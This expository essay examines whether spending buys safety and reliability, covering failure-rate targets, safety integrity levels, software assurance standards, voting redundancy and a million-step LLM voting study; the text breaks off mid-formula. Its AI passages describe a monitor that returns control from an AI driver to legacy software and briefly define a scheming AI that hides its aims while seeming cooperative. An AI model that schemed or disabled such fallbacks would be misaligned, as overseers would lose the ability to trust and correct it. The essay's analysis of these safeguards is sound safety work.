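# Buying safety and reliability with resources and time: the argument and its limits

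## The claim, and the terms it needs

Reliability engineering studies how often technical systems stop working, and the related field of safety engineering studies how often they hurt someone. Engineers in both fields add spare parts, test prototypes, check designs, prove properties of software and build barriers that limit the damage when something breaks. Each of these remedies takes money or time, and most help. One might naturally conclude that anyone who spends enough can make a system as safe and reliable as they wish.

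If that conclusion is true, every dangerous system is dangerous because somebody spent too little on it. If it is false, some systems should be built only in a reduced form, or not at all, whatever the budget. Whether it is true depends on what "safe", "reliable" and "enough" mean, and engineers use the first two more narrowly than people do in everyday speech.

### A controller that stops a train

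A computer on board a train reads the train's speed and position, and receives by radio the point up to which the signaller has cleared the track. The driver does the ordinary braking. If the train is about to run past that point, the computer must apply the emergency brake within one second, and at all other times it must not apply it.

The *reliability* of this controller is the probability that it meets its specification for a stated time under stated conditions. *Safety* is freedom from unacceptable risk of harm, whether or not the system does its job.

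A *fault* is a defect in the system, and it may go unnoticed for years. Suppose a programmer forgot that railway lines can slope, so the software calculates every braking distance as if the track were level. A *failure* is the event in which the system does not do what its specification requires. The faulty software causes no failure on flat routes, but when a train comes down a steep hill, the controller brakes too late and the train overruns. Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues make the same distinction in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*. They also place *error*, a wrong internal state, between fault and failure, and list reliability and safety as separate attributes.

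The relay that switches the brake can also wear out. This is a *random failure*, which has a physical cause and happens to different trains on different days. The forgotten slope causes a *systematic failure*, which comes from a mistake in requirements, design, code or training and is present in every copy, so every train with that software will brake late on that hill. A second relay is a good defence against wear, but running the same program on a second computer would not stop the train from braking late.

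Software failures are systematic, meaning that a program that fails once in given circumstances will fail in them every time. Probability still applies to them, as Littlewood and Strigini argue in *Software Reliability and Dependability* (2000). Nobody knows which situations the program will encounter next or which faults remain in it, since known faults would be fixed. Its failures are therefore unpredictable to an observer, and it makes sense to give software a numerical reliability target, just as one does for a relay.

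Such targets use two kinds of number. A *failure rate* is the expected number of failures per hour of operation. If a railway runs 200 trains for 5,000 hours each in a year, a million hours in all, and the controllers brake without cause twice, the failure rate λ for false stops is two per million hours. If the rate is constant, the probability of running for t hours without a false stop is e^(−λt). For one train over one year, this is e^(−0.01), or about 99 percent.

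The controller has to brake only when the driver has not, so its failures to prevent missed stops are better measured per demand than per hour. Engineers call this measure the *probability of failure on demand*, the chance that a system needed only in emergencies fails when the emergency comes. Suppose drivers across the fleet miss a braking point 500 times a year, and the controller fails on one demand in 10,000. The expected number of overruns is 500 × 1/10,000 = 0.05 a year, or one in twenty years. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) draws the same distinction, using a failure rate for systems that actively control a dangerous process and a probability of failure on demand for standby systems such as the emergency shutdown of a nuclear reactor. Standards set targets in both forms, some as strict as one catastrophic failure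 in a billion flight hours for airliners.

### Safe and useless, reliable and harmful

Safety and reliability are different properties. A train that never leaves the depot is perfectly safe, since it will not run into another train, but its reliability is zero because it carries nobody.

Ordinary design work has milder versions of the depot example, in which making a train safer also makes it less reliable in service. A train might have two controllers, either of which can apply the brake. If each misses one emergency in a thousand, and their failures are independent, both miss only one in a million. But if each also brakes without cause once in 10,000 hours, the train makes about two false stops in that time instead of one. An engineer who cared only about preventing overruns could keep adding controllers until false stops left the train hardly moving.

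The opposite case is a controller that meets its specification and still does harm. Suppose the specification assumes clean, dry rails. In autumn, wet leaves cover the track, the brake comes on within the required second, and the train slides into the one ahead. By the definition above, the controller did not fail. Littlewood and Strigini think that definitions tied to a written specification lead to paradox, and in their 2000 survey they prefer to define failure by the system's effect on its user. That is obviously the right measure for a passenger. The narrower definition is still useful for drawing attention to harm that meeting the specification perfectly would not prevent.

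Winther and Fredriksen (2025), in *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI*, base a design strategy on the difference between safety and reliability. They argue that safety is never the main purpose of a new system. People build a train to get somewhere, and then have to manage the danger it creates. Railways do this with signals that switch to "stop" when the equipment detects certain failure conditions. An artificial intelligence (AI) system could then drive the train, perhaps to save energy, while the old braking controller stays in place and works independently of it. If the AI misjudges its approach to a signal, the controller applies the brake and the passengers arrive late. Winther and Fredriksen call this a reliability problem, which is much easier to handle than a safety problem because engineers usually need far less rigorous evidence for reliability. They also propose a monitor that tracks the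 train's state and returns control to the old driving software before the emergency brake has to act.

This is sound advice, but the division is less clean than they suggest. In the example with 500 demands a year, if the AI driver misses braking points ten times as often as human drivers did, the controller faces 5,000 demands. At one failure in 10,000 demands, the expected number of overruns rises from one in twenty years to one in two, even though the controller is as reliable as before. Missed braking points are therefore a danger as well as a nuisance for the timetable, which is a reason to take the monitor seriously as a safety device.

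The strategy also needs a harmless state that the system can move to, and enough time to get there. Stopping is such a state for a train, but not for an aircraft at cruising height. For systems with no separate safety function, Winther and Fredriksen ask designers to support three claims: that the monitor detects trouble and switches over in time, that the old software can then recover, and that neither the AI nor the monitor can disable the old software. They concede that all of this depends on how fast the system can change state.

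The claim that effort buys safety is interesting only if the system's function is held fixed. Otherwise it is trivially true, because a railway can prevent overruns at no cost by keeping its trains in the depot. To state the claim fairly for the railway, we would fix the routes, the speeds, the timetable and a limit on false stops, and then ask how far money and time can reduce overruns.

### Three versions of the claim

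Even with the function fixed, people who say that enough effort makes a system safe may mean any of the following:

- (A) For any target short of perfection, some finite effort achieves it.
- (B) For any target short of perfection, some finite effort also demonstrates, before the system enters service, that it has met the target.
- (C) The effort is affordable and worthwhile.

In symbols, A is the claim that for every failure probability ε greater than zero, a finite effort E(ε) gets the system down to ε. E(ε) may grow without limit as ε shrinks, so no single budget need meet every target. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy concludes in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* that the best anyone can hope for is safer AI, never completely safe AI, and that this is not enough when the survival of humanity is at stake. A defender of A can accept the first conclusion, because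 A covers only probabilities above zero. Whether the second follows depends on the size of the remaining risk, which, if A is true, enough effort can bring down to any level above zero. A catastrophe with a yearly probability of one in a hundred has a 63 percent chance of happening within a century. At one in a million a year, the chance over a thousand years is about 0.1 percent.

Among AI developers, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, comes close to asserting A. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that nobody can reduce risks to "precisely zero" but that the right choices can make them "very small". His essay from two months earlier, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that spending one or two extra years on alignment (the work of making AI systems act as people intend) before AI models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk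 of something going seriously wrong. Another Anthropic employee, writing for himself in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, argues for holding capabilities back from the premise that "Safety progress takes time". None of these claims is quite A, because "very small" is one unspecified level of risk and A covers every level.

B differs because a system can meet its target without anyone being able to know that it does. Littlewood and Strigini separate three tasks facing a buyer of critical software: choosing the target, building a system that meets it, and gaining confidence that the system does. Their later survey gives the example of AT&T's 4ESS telephone switches, which were out of service for less than two hours per forty years. Engineers learned this from the switches' record over extremely long use. A railway cannot wait for such a record because it needs confidence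 in its system before it carries passengers.

The same gap exists with AI. An AI is *scheming* if it hides aims of its own while appearing to cooperate. *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases* says that an 80 percent chance of safety may be much easier to achieve than great confidence in safety. Even on the essay's very optimistic assumptions, a developer would still need evidence with a likelihood ratio of 13 to 1 (evidence thirteen times as probable if the system is safe as if it is not) to bring existential risk down to 0.25 percent. That implies a starting risk of about 3 percent. A developer may be unable to produce such evidence even if its system is harmless.

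C concerns how much time and resources safety requires, and Amodei's critics object to it most strongly. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, argues that making the risk very small takes "many years of slowdown", which is longer than the United States' lead over China and so probably requires an international agreement. This objection is compatible with A. Lifland also doubts that B holds at present, because he expects decisions to block a model to remain contested judgment calls given the current science of risk assessment. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, describes Amodei as believing that "operational excellence" and a moderate amount of caution will reduce the risks to an acceptable level. Mowshowitz grants that safeguards solve most of the problems of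 today's systems in practice, but he finds Anthropic's intended standard "woefully inadequate" for the systems that come next. Amodei, Lifland and Mowshowitz could all accept A and still disagree about almost everything a legislature has to decide.

### The argument in four premises

None of these writers sets out a full argument for the claim. The following premises are a reconstruction of what it would take:

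1. Every failure has a cause that someone can remove or mask.
2. Each remedy has a finite cost.
3. Remedies do not add new failures as fast as they remove old ones.
4. Evidence can keep pace with the target.

The first three premises are meant to establish A, and a short proof shows that they do, at least when remedies add no failures. Suppose the possible causes of failure are numbered from largest to smallest, perhaps without end, and cause i contributes λᵢ failures per hour. The system fails at a finite rate, so the λᵢ have a finite sum, and the part of that sum left after the first N causes shrinks towards zero as N grows. For any target above zero, treating enough of the largest causes therefore brings the remaining failure rate below it. This takes a finite number of remedies, each at a finite cost, so the total cost is finite even if the list of causes is not. The proof's weakness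 is that it assumes the engineer already has this list, which no real engineer does. Somebody has to find each cause before anyone can treat it, so premise 2 has to cover the cost of finding causes as well as treating them.

Premise 1 fits the field's existing classification of its methods. Avižienis and colleagues divide them into fault prevention, fault removal, fault tolerance and fault forecasting. Prevention and removal take causes away, and tolerance masks them. Forecasting estimates what remains, so it belongs with premise 4. Premise 1 has strong support for random failures. Littlewood and Strigini note that copies of an unreliable part can form a system of arbitrarily high reliability if they fail independently, but add that independence is often an unreasonable assumption.

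However, some causes lie outside what the engineer is paying to improve. A train at 160 km/h that brakes at 1.2 metres per second squared needs about 820 metres to stop. If someone steps onto the track 300 metres ahead, no controller can stop the train in time, however much the railway has spent on it, but fences and footbridges can help keep people off the track. The premise is therefore more plausible for a whole railway than for one controller on a train, though improving the whole railway also costs more.

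Premise 2 gets support from Andrej Karpathy, who led work on self-driving at Tesla from 2017 to 2022. He told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that progress there is a "march of nines", in which going from 90 percent to 99 percent takes a certain amount of work and each further nine takes the same amount again. If each nine takes an amount of work c, reaching a failure probability of 10⁻ⁿ takes n × c, which is finite for every n and grows slowly as the failure probability falls. Karpathy guessed that his five years at Tesla had covered two or three nines. At that pace, six more would take ten to fifteen years. He meant the phrase as a warning about demonstrations that look finished but are not. The assumption that every nine takes the same work is optimistic, because in records of software debugging each gain in reliability takes more work than the last.

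Premise 3 is easy to overlook. If each round of repairs clears all the known faults but introduces new ones that fail at a fraction r of the old rate, then after k rounds the failure rate is rᵏ times the original. With r at 0.2, five rounds cut the rate to about a three-thousandth of the original, but with r at 1, repairs never lower it. The premise needs r to stay below some fixed value less than 1 even when only subtle faults are left, and nothing guarantees that. If every repair carries some fixed risk of its own, the failure rate eventually reaches a level at which the next repair adds as much danger as it removes, and A is false for every target below that level. Littlewood and Strigini note that the harm a bad fix can do has no upper bound. They report in the 2000 survey that the British nuclear industry assumes any change to a program makes it a new program, whose reliability must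 be proved from scratch.

B also needs premise 4. Demonstrating a tenfold lower failure rate by testing alone takes roughly ten times as much testing, so our ability to show that a system is reliable may fall short long before our ability to build one does. If premise 4 fails but the other three hold, the railway could have a controller that meets its target, but the regulator would have no good grounds for letting it run.

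## What standards demand and where the figures come from

Someone has to choose a number before anyone can judge whether a system is safe enough. The most famous one in engineering is for airliners, where a system failure that would bring down the aircraft may occur at most about once in a billion flight hours. That figure came from a rough accident rate, a rough estimate of the share of accidents caused by system failures, and a round number, rather than from long research into how much danger passengers will accept.

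### One in a billion flight hours

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies airliners in the United States. An appendix to its guide for manufacturers, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), traces the figure to the 1960s, when the British aviation authority was certifying Concorde. The authority put the probability of a severe accident at about one in a million per flight hour (10⁻⁶) and estimated that hazards in the design of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of those accidents. Together, these hazards should therefore cause fewer than one severe accident in ten million flight hours (10⁻⁷ per hour).

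To check a design against that ceiling, someone would have to analyse every hazard on the aircraft and add up the results, which the authority found onerous and not very practical. So it assumed that an aircraft has no more than a hundred *catastrophic failure conditions*, and gave each an equal share. A failure condition is a state of the aircraft that failures can bring about, such as the loss of all pitch control. It is catastrophic if it would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. The derivation fits on one line:

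10⁻⁶ accidents per hour × 1/10 due to systems ÷ 100 failure conditions = 10⁻⁹ per hour for each condition

Nobody had counted the hundred conditions, and the older European guidance, *AMJ25.1309 Change15*, describes the number as "assumed, arbitrarily". The assumption is still useful because it lets the engineers who design the rudder show that their part is good enough without waiting for the engineers who design the fuel system. But it limits the total accident rate only if the count is about right. With a thousand conditions, each at its limit, systems alone would cause 10⁻⁶ accidents per hour, the rate the authority attributed to all causes together. The FAA also accepts a calculated value up to three times the limit as being "on the order of" 10⁻⁹, so even a hundred conditions could add up to 3 × 10⁻⁷.

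Probably few conditions are exactly at the limit. The FAA has kept the Concorde values because airliner systems have proved acceptably safe in service. That is a respectable reason, but the safety record comes from a whole approach to aircraft design, and the values are one of its several parts. The FAA also denies that the values are accident-rate goals.

The US regulation sets a verbal standard for catastrophic conditions, which must be "extremely improbable". The FAA explains this to mean that nobody expects such a condition to occur during the entire operational life of all aircraft of one type. Littlewood and Strigini compared this standard with the figure of 10⁻⁹ per hour. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying about 3,300 hours a year for 30 years, accumulates about 100 million hours. At 10⁻⁹ per hour, the chance that a given condition ever occurs in that fleet is about 0.1. They consider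 this a reasonable requirement for one critical system among many.

If a hundred conditions all sat at the limit, though, the same fleet would have about ten catastrophes on average. Some types also fly far more than 100 million hours. The computer scientist Rushby, in *Assurance For Increasingly Autonomous (IA) Safety Critical Systems*, puts the operational life of a type at about a billion hours, by which time a single condition at the limit has a 63 percent chance of having occurred at least once. The design of a very successful aircraft could therefore meet the numerical limit without meeting the requirement as worded. The FAA does not accept a calculated 10⁻⁹ as sufficient if experience indicates that the condition can happen.

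Engineers reach a failure rate of one in a billion hours by multiplying the probabilities of separate failures, since no single valve or relay comes with a rate that low. They have to combine failures because US rules forbid any catastrophic condition that a single failure could cause, however unlikely that failure is. In one of the FAA's examples, a failure that can go unnoticed has a 1 in 1,000 probability of being present at any time, and the remaining part fails at 10⁻⁶ per hour. If the two failures are independent, they coincide at 1/1,000 × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁹ per hour. The FAA concedes that data on component failures are rarely precise enough for accurate estimates, which is why it writes "on the order of".

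### Levels for plants, trains and cars

Most industries have no single figure like the one for airliners and instead set a figure for each hazard. Suppose a process in a chemical plant overheats once in ten years, and the owner and the regulator will tolerate an explosion once in 20,000 years. An automatic shutdown system may then fail on at most one demand in 2,000, a probability of failure on demand of 5 × 10⁻⁴.

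The international standard IEC 61508, which covers electronic safety systems across industry, sorts such targets into four safety integrity levels (SILs). Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, reproduce the bands:

| Level | On-demand operation: probability of failure on demand | Frequent or continuous operation: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
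| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

The shutdown system in the chemical plant needs SIL 3. The on-demand column covers systems that have to act at most about once a year, and at that frequency the two columns agree. A year has 8,760 hours, so a system that faces one demand a year and fails on one demand in 10,000 fails to act about once in 88 million hours, or 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ failures per hour. That is close to the border between SIL 3 and SIL 4 in both columns.

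Railways in Europe use the same hourly bands, under the standard EN 50129. The fleet in the earlier example had 0.05 overruns in a million train-hours, or 5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, which falls in the band for SIL 3. Some railway buyers have asked for much lower failure rates. Littlewood and Strigini cite a safety processor for urban trains that must fail less than once in 10¹² hours. At that rate, a thousand processors running day and night should produce one failure in about 114,000 years.

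The standard for cars is ISO 26262. Its users rate each hazardous event by how badly it could hurt someone, how often the situation arises and how easily the driver could still control the car (Salako and Muhammad, 2026, *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*). They use these ratings to assign an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from A to D, which sets how rigorous the development must be and how independent its checks must be. For random hardware failures at ASIL D, the strictest level, the standard also gives a target of less than 10⁻⁸ per hour. That is only ten times looser than the figure for airliners, but there are many cars. Ten million cars, each driven for 300 hours a year and failing at exactly this rate, would have about 30 such failures a year for each hazard.

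A less strict target is sometimes the right one. Littlewood and Strigini point out that surgery by humans is quite failure-prone, so a moderately dependable surgical robot could still reduce the risk to patients. Military aircraft often have lower safety requirements than civil ones, because the sophisticated technology that protects the crew from the enemy makes it harder to keep the aircraft simple. In both cases, the target depends on a judgment about the alternative.

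### Software gets a grade

All of these calculations use the failure rates of parts, which a manufacturer can measure by running a thousand relays and counting how many wear out. Nobody has comparable data on how often a newly written program will brake too late because its programmer forgot about slopes. The aviation requirement of 10⁻⁹ therefore excludes software faults, as Littlewood and Strigini note.

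The standard DO-178C sets a different kind of requirement for airborne software. The worst failure condition that the software could cause determines its level, and the level determines how much work its developers must do and document. Rapita Systems, which sells tools for testing such software, gives the number of objectives at each level. The table below lists these numbers beside the FAA's limits for the failure conditions.

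| Software level | Worst failure condition | Limit for that condition, per flight hour | Objectives | Of these, with independent checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | 71 | 33 |
| B | Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | 69 | 21 |
| C | Major | 10⁻⁵ | 62 | 8 |
| D | Minor | 10⁻³ (no calculation required) | 26 | 5 |
| E | No effect on safety | None | 0 | 0 |

An objective is a task with a result that someone can inspect. At level C, for example, the tests must execute every statement in the program. At level B they must also produce every outcome of every decision, and at level A they must show that each condition within a decision can change that decision's outcome by itself. Independent checking means someone other than the developer does the checking.

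DO-178C states, in a passage that Daniels and Tudor quote, that developing software to a level "does not imply the assignment of a failure rate for that software". The top row of the table therefore does not show that level A software fails less than once in a billion hours. The table gives a good reason for this warning. Between level B and level A, the permitted rate for the failure condition falls by a factor of a hundred and the developers take on two more objectives and twelve more independent checks, but nobody has derived the factor of a hundred from that extra work.

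IEC 61508 makes a similar division. Each SIL sets a failure rate for random hardware failures and a list of recommended techniques for software. The standard gives measurement a larger role than DO-178C does. It highly recommends statistical testing for validating software at SIL 4, and one of its annexes lists how much failure-free operation would support each level. But the annex is only advice, and it applies only if the software has run unchanged, under the same conditions as in its future use, and every failure was noticed. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture*, a chapter on assessing critical systems, judges these conditions so demanding that the guidance is nearly useless for most software.

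### Why regulators accept rigour

The FAA gives a practical reason. Engineers used to find design errors by testing a system exhaustively, and they still can for simple equipment. In a complex system, they either cannot determine all the possible states or cannot run all the tests required. Even a function that takes two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, and trying them all at a billion tests a second would take 585 years. Measuring the failure rate in operation would take far more flying hours than a manufacturer can log before certification.

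Software designers also lack a means of control that other engineers have. Littlewood and Strigini observe that a mechanical engineer can to some extent choose how reliable a part will be by setting its dimensions and the way it is manufactured, for example by making a bolt thicker so that it holds more. Programs have no equivalent setting, because they do not get gradually worse as the load rises. A program can handle one combination of inputs correctly and fail on the next.

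Software is one of several exceptions. The FAA also exempts equipment for evacuating passengers from its probability requirement and instead prescribes design features, because too many factors can lead to an evacuation for anyone to calculate the odds. The agency considers it impossible at present to quantify the probability of a mistake by the crew or a mechanic. It is sensible to ask for the best practice known when nobody can produce a trustworthy number.

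Daniels and Tudor go further and think engineers should stop asking for a figure for software reliability. They say software doesn't wear out or corrode, so it has no failure rate, and an engineer who asks for a figure should expect 1 or 0. This seems too strong, because a faulty program, like the one that didn't account for slopes, fails only in some situations.

Littlewood and Strigini start from the opposite premise, arguing that it is unreasonable to exempt software when engineers quantify every other risk. Suppose the hardware analysis puts the rate of a catastrophic condition at 10⁻⁹ per hour, but an undiscovered software fault causes the same condition at 10⁻⁷ per hour. The true rate is then about a hundred times the calculated one, and nobody could tell this from the hardware calculation, however careful it was. Although the exemption is reasonable for the developer, it leaves the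 regulator with a total that omits what may be the largest term.

The arrangement would still be sound if a given degree of rigour reliably produced a given failure rate. But Peter Ladkin, a specialist in safety-critical systems, wrote in *Taking Software Seriously* (2005) that "no reliable correlation has ever been demonstrated" between following a model of the development process and the quality of the product. His example was the Capability Maturity Model, which grades an organisation's procedures. DO-178C requires more evidence about the program itself, including tests traced to requirements, so his objection is weaker against the claim that the standard produces good software, but it applies fully to any inference from "level A" to "10⁻⁹".

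European regulators have also shown some doubts. Daniels and Tudor, one of whom attended the meeting, report that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) refused to rely on rigorous development alone to prevent an error that would disable all flight controls at once. They say that EASA favours dissimilar software, in which separate teams write different programs for the same job, and that the FAA holds a different opinion. EASA's worry follows from the rule about single failures. Flight computers that run the same program share its mistakes, and under the FAA's own guidance any set of failures counts as one failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. EASA would have had much less reason to ask for more if it had been confident that level A work makes such a mistake extremely improbable.

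### Limits on what a nuclear operator may claim

Nuclear regulators have dealt with the missing number differently, by limiting the reliability anyone may claim for a system. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* gives the British limit for common-cause failures, in which one shared cause defeats several redundant parts, as 10⁻⁵ per operating hour. Applicants may not claim a lower probability, however good their equipment is. The limit covers every shared cause, including software mistakes, which are among the most important. For any single system that contains software, the international nuclear standard IEC 61226 suggests a limit of about 10⁻⁴ failures per demand, even if the developers met the highest quality criteria.

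The effect on the arithmetic is drastic. The chapter considers a system with two channels, either of which can make the plant safe. Leaving shared causes aside, it estimates the chance of dangerous failure at 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁶. If C is the probability of a common-cause failure, the total is

C + (1 − C) × 10⁻⁶

and with C at the limit of 10⁻⁵ this comes to about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. Now suppose the owner spends heavily and makes each channel's contribution ten times smaller. Their product falls to 10⁻⁸, a hundredth of what it was, and the total falls to 1.001 × 10⁻⁵. The owner has bought a claim that is 9 percent better. An applicant who needs a much lower figure has to add protection that does not share the cause, for example a shutdown system that contains no software, or make emergencies rarer in the first place.

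The extra money may well have made the plant safer, but the regulator deliberately does not allow a stronger safety claim, because it does not believe the evidence can support one. Ladkin would presumably approve. He describes how organisations set themselves targets of less than one accident per million hours, and how he and his colleagues then look for mistakes in the supporting arguments, "at which we inevitably succeed". He recommends giving up such claims altogether.

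A cap has weaknesses too. It is a round number, like the hundred failure conditions on an airliner, and it gives the same credit to a very good system as to one that barely reaches it. It also does not show that a particular system is as good as the cap. A bad program may fail on one demand in fifty, so the applicant must still produce evidence that the system achieves 10⁻⁴. The cap does prevent a plant from looking safe only because somebody multiplied two optimistic numbers.

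### Machine learning

Machine learning makes rigour much harder to grade. Rushby explains that the usual kind of assurance depends on requirements, a visible design and records of development, whereas a learned system has only its training data. A programmer can write down the rule that a car must brake when an obstacle is closer than its stopping distance, point to the lines of code that carry it out and test each of them. Nobody can write a comparable rule for what a pedestrian looks like in a camera image, and no line in a trained network carries one out. A reviewer could confirm that the tests executed every statement of the software that runs the network and still learn almost nothing about whether the network recognises pedestrians.

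Road vehicle standards have adapted the most to AI. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, while ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when everything works as designed, like the train that braked on time and slid on wet leaves. A network that misses a pedestrian in fog is mostly a hazard of the second kind, since no part of it has broken. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, tailors and extends both standards for AI. Salako and Muhammad describe it as a framework for building convincing safety claims, but it doesn't set a required failure rate for networks.

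Outside the car industry, ISO and IEC published the technical report TR 5469 on functional safety and AI in 2024. It sorts AI technologies by whether existing safety standards can cover them wholly, partly or not at all. The report sets no numerical targets, and a technical report cannot impose requirements. ISO and IEC began work on a technical specification, TS 22440, to supply the requirements. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 offers little guidance on AI. It lists AI as a technique for correcting faults and recommends against that use at SIL 2 and above. Its SIL bands apply to a safety function whatever technology carries it out, but they give developers no method for showing that a neural network falls within a particular band.

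In aviation, EASA's 2024 guidance extends its earlier work on *learning assurance*. An applicant has to justify the choice of data and show that the trained model will work on inputs outside the training set. The applicant also proposes the performance measures and target values, but the limits on failure conditions are the same as for any other equipment. SAE International and EUROCAE, which write many of the industry's technical standards, have been preparing a joint standard for developing aircraft products that use AI. Like DO-178C, it is a process standard, under which developers show what work they did.

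The European Union's AI Act is the broadest of these documents and the least specific. Article 15 will require high-risk AI systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness, and will require their providers to state the level of accuracy in the instructions for use. The high-risk category includes both safety components of a city's water supply and programs that rank job applicants, but the Act doesn't set a minimum accuracy for either.

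## Building a reliable system from unreliable parts

To meet a target of one failure in a billion hours, engineers have to build a system that is more reliable than any of its parts. They usually do this through *redundancy*, giving several parts the same job so that the system still works when some of them fail. The mathematics of redundancy is the strongest support for the claim that effort can achieve any level of reliability. The mathematics depends on the parts failing independently, meaning that one part's failure doesn't make another's more likely.

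### Two votes out of three

Suppose a train carries three braking computers, and a voter (a simple device that compares their outputs) passes on whatever at least two of them decide. Each computer decides wrongly with probability p, independently of the others. All three are wrong with probability p³. Exactly two are wrong with probability 3p²(1 − p), because any one of the three could be the one that is right. The train therefore gets a wrong decision with probability

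p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = 3p² − 2p³

If each computer is wrong once in 100 times, the three together are wrong about three times in 10,000. Adding more computers helps just as much, as the middle column of this table shows.

| Computers voting | Wrong decisions if each computer errs 1% of the time | Wrong decisions if each errs 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻² | 0.40 |
| 3 | 3.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.35 |
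| 5 | 9.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.32 |
| 7 | 3.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.29 |
| 9 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.27 |
| 11 | 4.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.25 |

Eleven mediocre computers together reach a level of reliability that no single computer could. Each extra pair divides the error by about 30, so reducing it by another factor of ten takes about 1.4 more computers, no matter how many the train already has. This follows from the arithmetic, and it matches the pattern Karpathy described for self-driving cars, where each additional nine of reliability takes the same amount of work.

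The right-hand column shows the results for poor computers. When each computer is wrong 40 percent of the time, adding more improves the majority's accuracy only slowly. At exactly 50 percent, adding more doesn't help. Above 50 percent, each added computer makes the majority more likely to be wrong, because voting amplifies whatever tendency the computers already have.

### Relays, gates and neurons

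The pair of braking controllers in the earlier example missed fewer emergencies than one controller did, but made more false stops. In 1956, Edward Moore and Claude Shannon showed how to reduce both kinds of failure at once. They studied relays, which are electrically operated switches. A relay can stay open when it should close, or stay closed when it should open. Suppose an engineer wires two relays in series, so that current passes only if both close, and connects this pair in parallel with a second pair like it. If each relay is closed with probability x, the group of four conducts with probability

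1 − (1 − x²)² = 2x² − x⁴

Suppose each relay fails in either direction once in 100 operations. When the relays should be closed, each conducts with probability x = 0.99, and the group of four fails to conduct about once in 2,500 operations. When they should be open, x is 0.01, and the group conducts by mistake about once in 5,000. Replacing each of the four relays with its own group of four, for 16 in all, reduces both kinds of failure to less than one in a million operations.

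An engineer can repeat this step until the circuit meets its reliability target. Moore and Shannon proved that even very bad relays are good enough, as long as a relay is more likely to be closed when it should be than when it should not. Worse relays only require a larger network. For relay circuits, this amounts to a proof of claim A, that some finite effort achieves any target short of perfection. The proof assumes that the relays fail independently and that the wires between them never fail.

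A computer is harder, because its voters are themselves parts that can fail. The mathematician John von Neumann (1956), in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, dealt with circuits in which every gate, including the gates that vote, errs with some probability ε. If each of the three signals that enter a voter is wrong with probability η, its output is wrong with probability

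ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³)

If voters err 1 percent of the time and their input signals are wrong 10 percent of the time, one round of voting reduces the error to 3.7 percent, and further rounds bring it to just over 1 percent. It never gets lower because the last voter errs 1 percent of the time even when all its inputs are right. If voters err more than one time in six, repeated voting cannot preserve the signal, and after enough operations the output is no better than a coin toss.

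To avoid being limited by the last voter's reliability, von Neumann used a bundle of wires, rather than a single wire, to carry each signal. The bundle counts as "on" if nearly all its wires are on. Every operation corrupts a few wires, so extra gates vote among wires from the bundle to restore it before the errors accumulate. The chance that too many wires are wrong at once falls exponentially as the bundle gets wider. *Lectures on Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms* (Leverentz and Thomas, 2018) summarises the result as showing that enough redundancy can drive the probability of error to zero.

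Von Neumann's examples needed thousands of wires for each signal. Gács (1986) explains why some such overhead is unavoidable when parts fail at a constant rate. Information stored anywhere in the machine decays, so the machine has to keep repairing it everywhere at the same time. The neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch recalls in *Reliable Systems Using Unreliable Units* that von Neumann was unhappy with his findings because, to get acceptable reliability, he had to assume neurons better than he could expect to find in a real brain. His theorem shows how to build a highly reliable machine from parts that are already good, but it doesn't help when gates err one time in five.

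### A million steps without an error

Voting may also help correct the reasoning mistakes of large language models, programs trained to produce text, even though these mistakes differ from the physical failures of relays and gates. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, November 2025) reports that a system called MAKER completed a million-step task without errors.

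The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of discs of different sizes. The player must move the whole stack to another peg, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With D discs the shortest solution takes 2ᴰ − 1 moves, so 20 discs take 1,048,575. In experiments earlier in 2025, the best reasoning models could usually solve the puzzle with five or six discs, but their success rate dropped to zero with more discs. A model that gets each move right 99 percent of the time makes its first mistake after about 100 moves on average.

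Meyerson and colleagues asked the model for one move at a time. Each request contained the strategy, the current position of the discs and the previous move, and the model had to return the next move and the resulting position. The system repeated the request until one answer had k more votes than any other, then moved to the next step.

The success rate of this rule is easy to work out when only one wrong answer competes with the right one. Take any sequence of votes in which the right answer wins, and swap every right vote for a wrong one and the reverse. The result is a sequence in which the wrong answer wins. The winner always has exactly k more votes than the loser, so the first sequence is (p/(1 − p))ᵏ times as likely as the second, where p is the probability that a single vote is right. Since the same ratio holds for every such pair of sequences, the odds of a right decision are (p/(1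 − p))ᵏ to 1. A single step therefore succeeds with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

and a run of s steps succeeds with that number raised to the power s:

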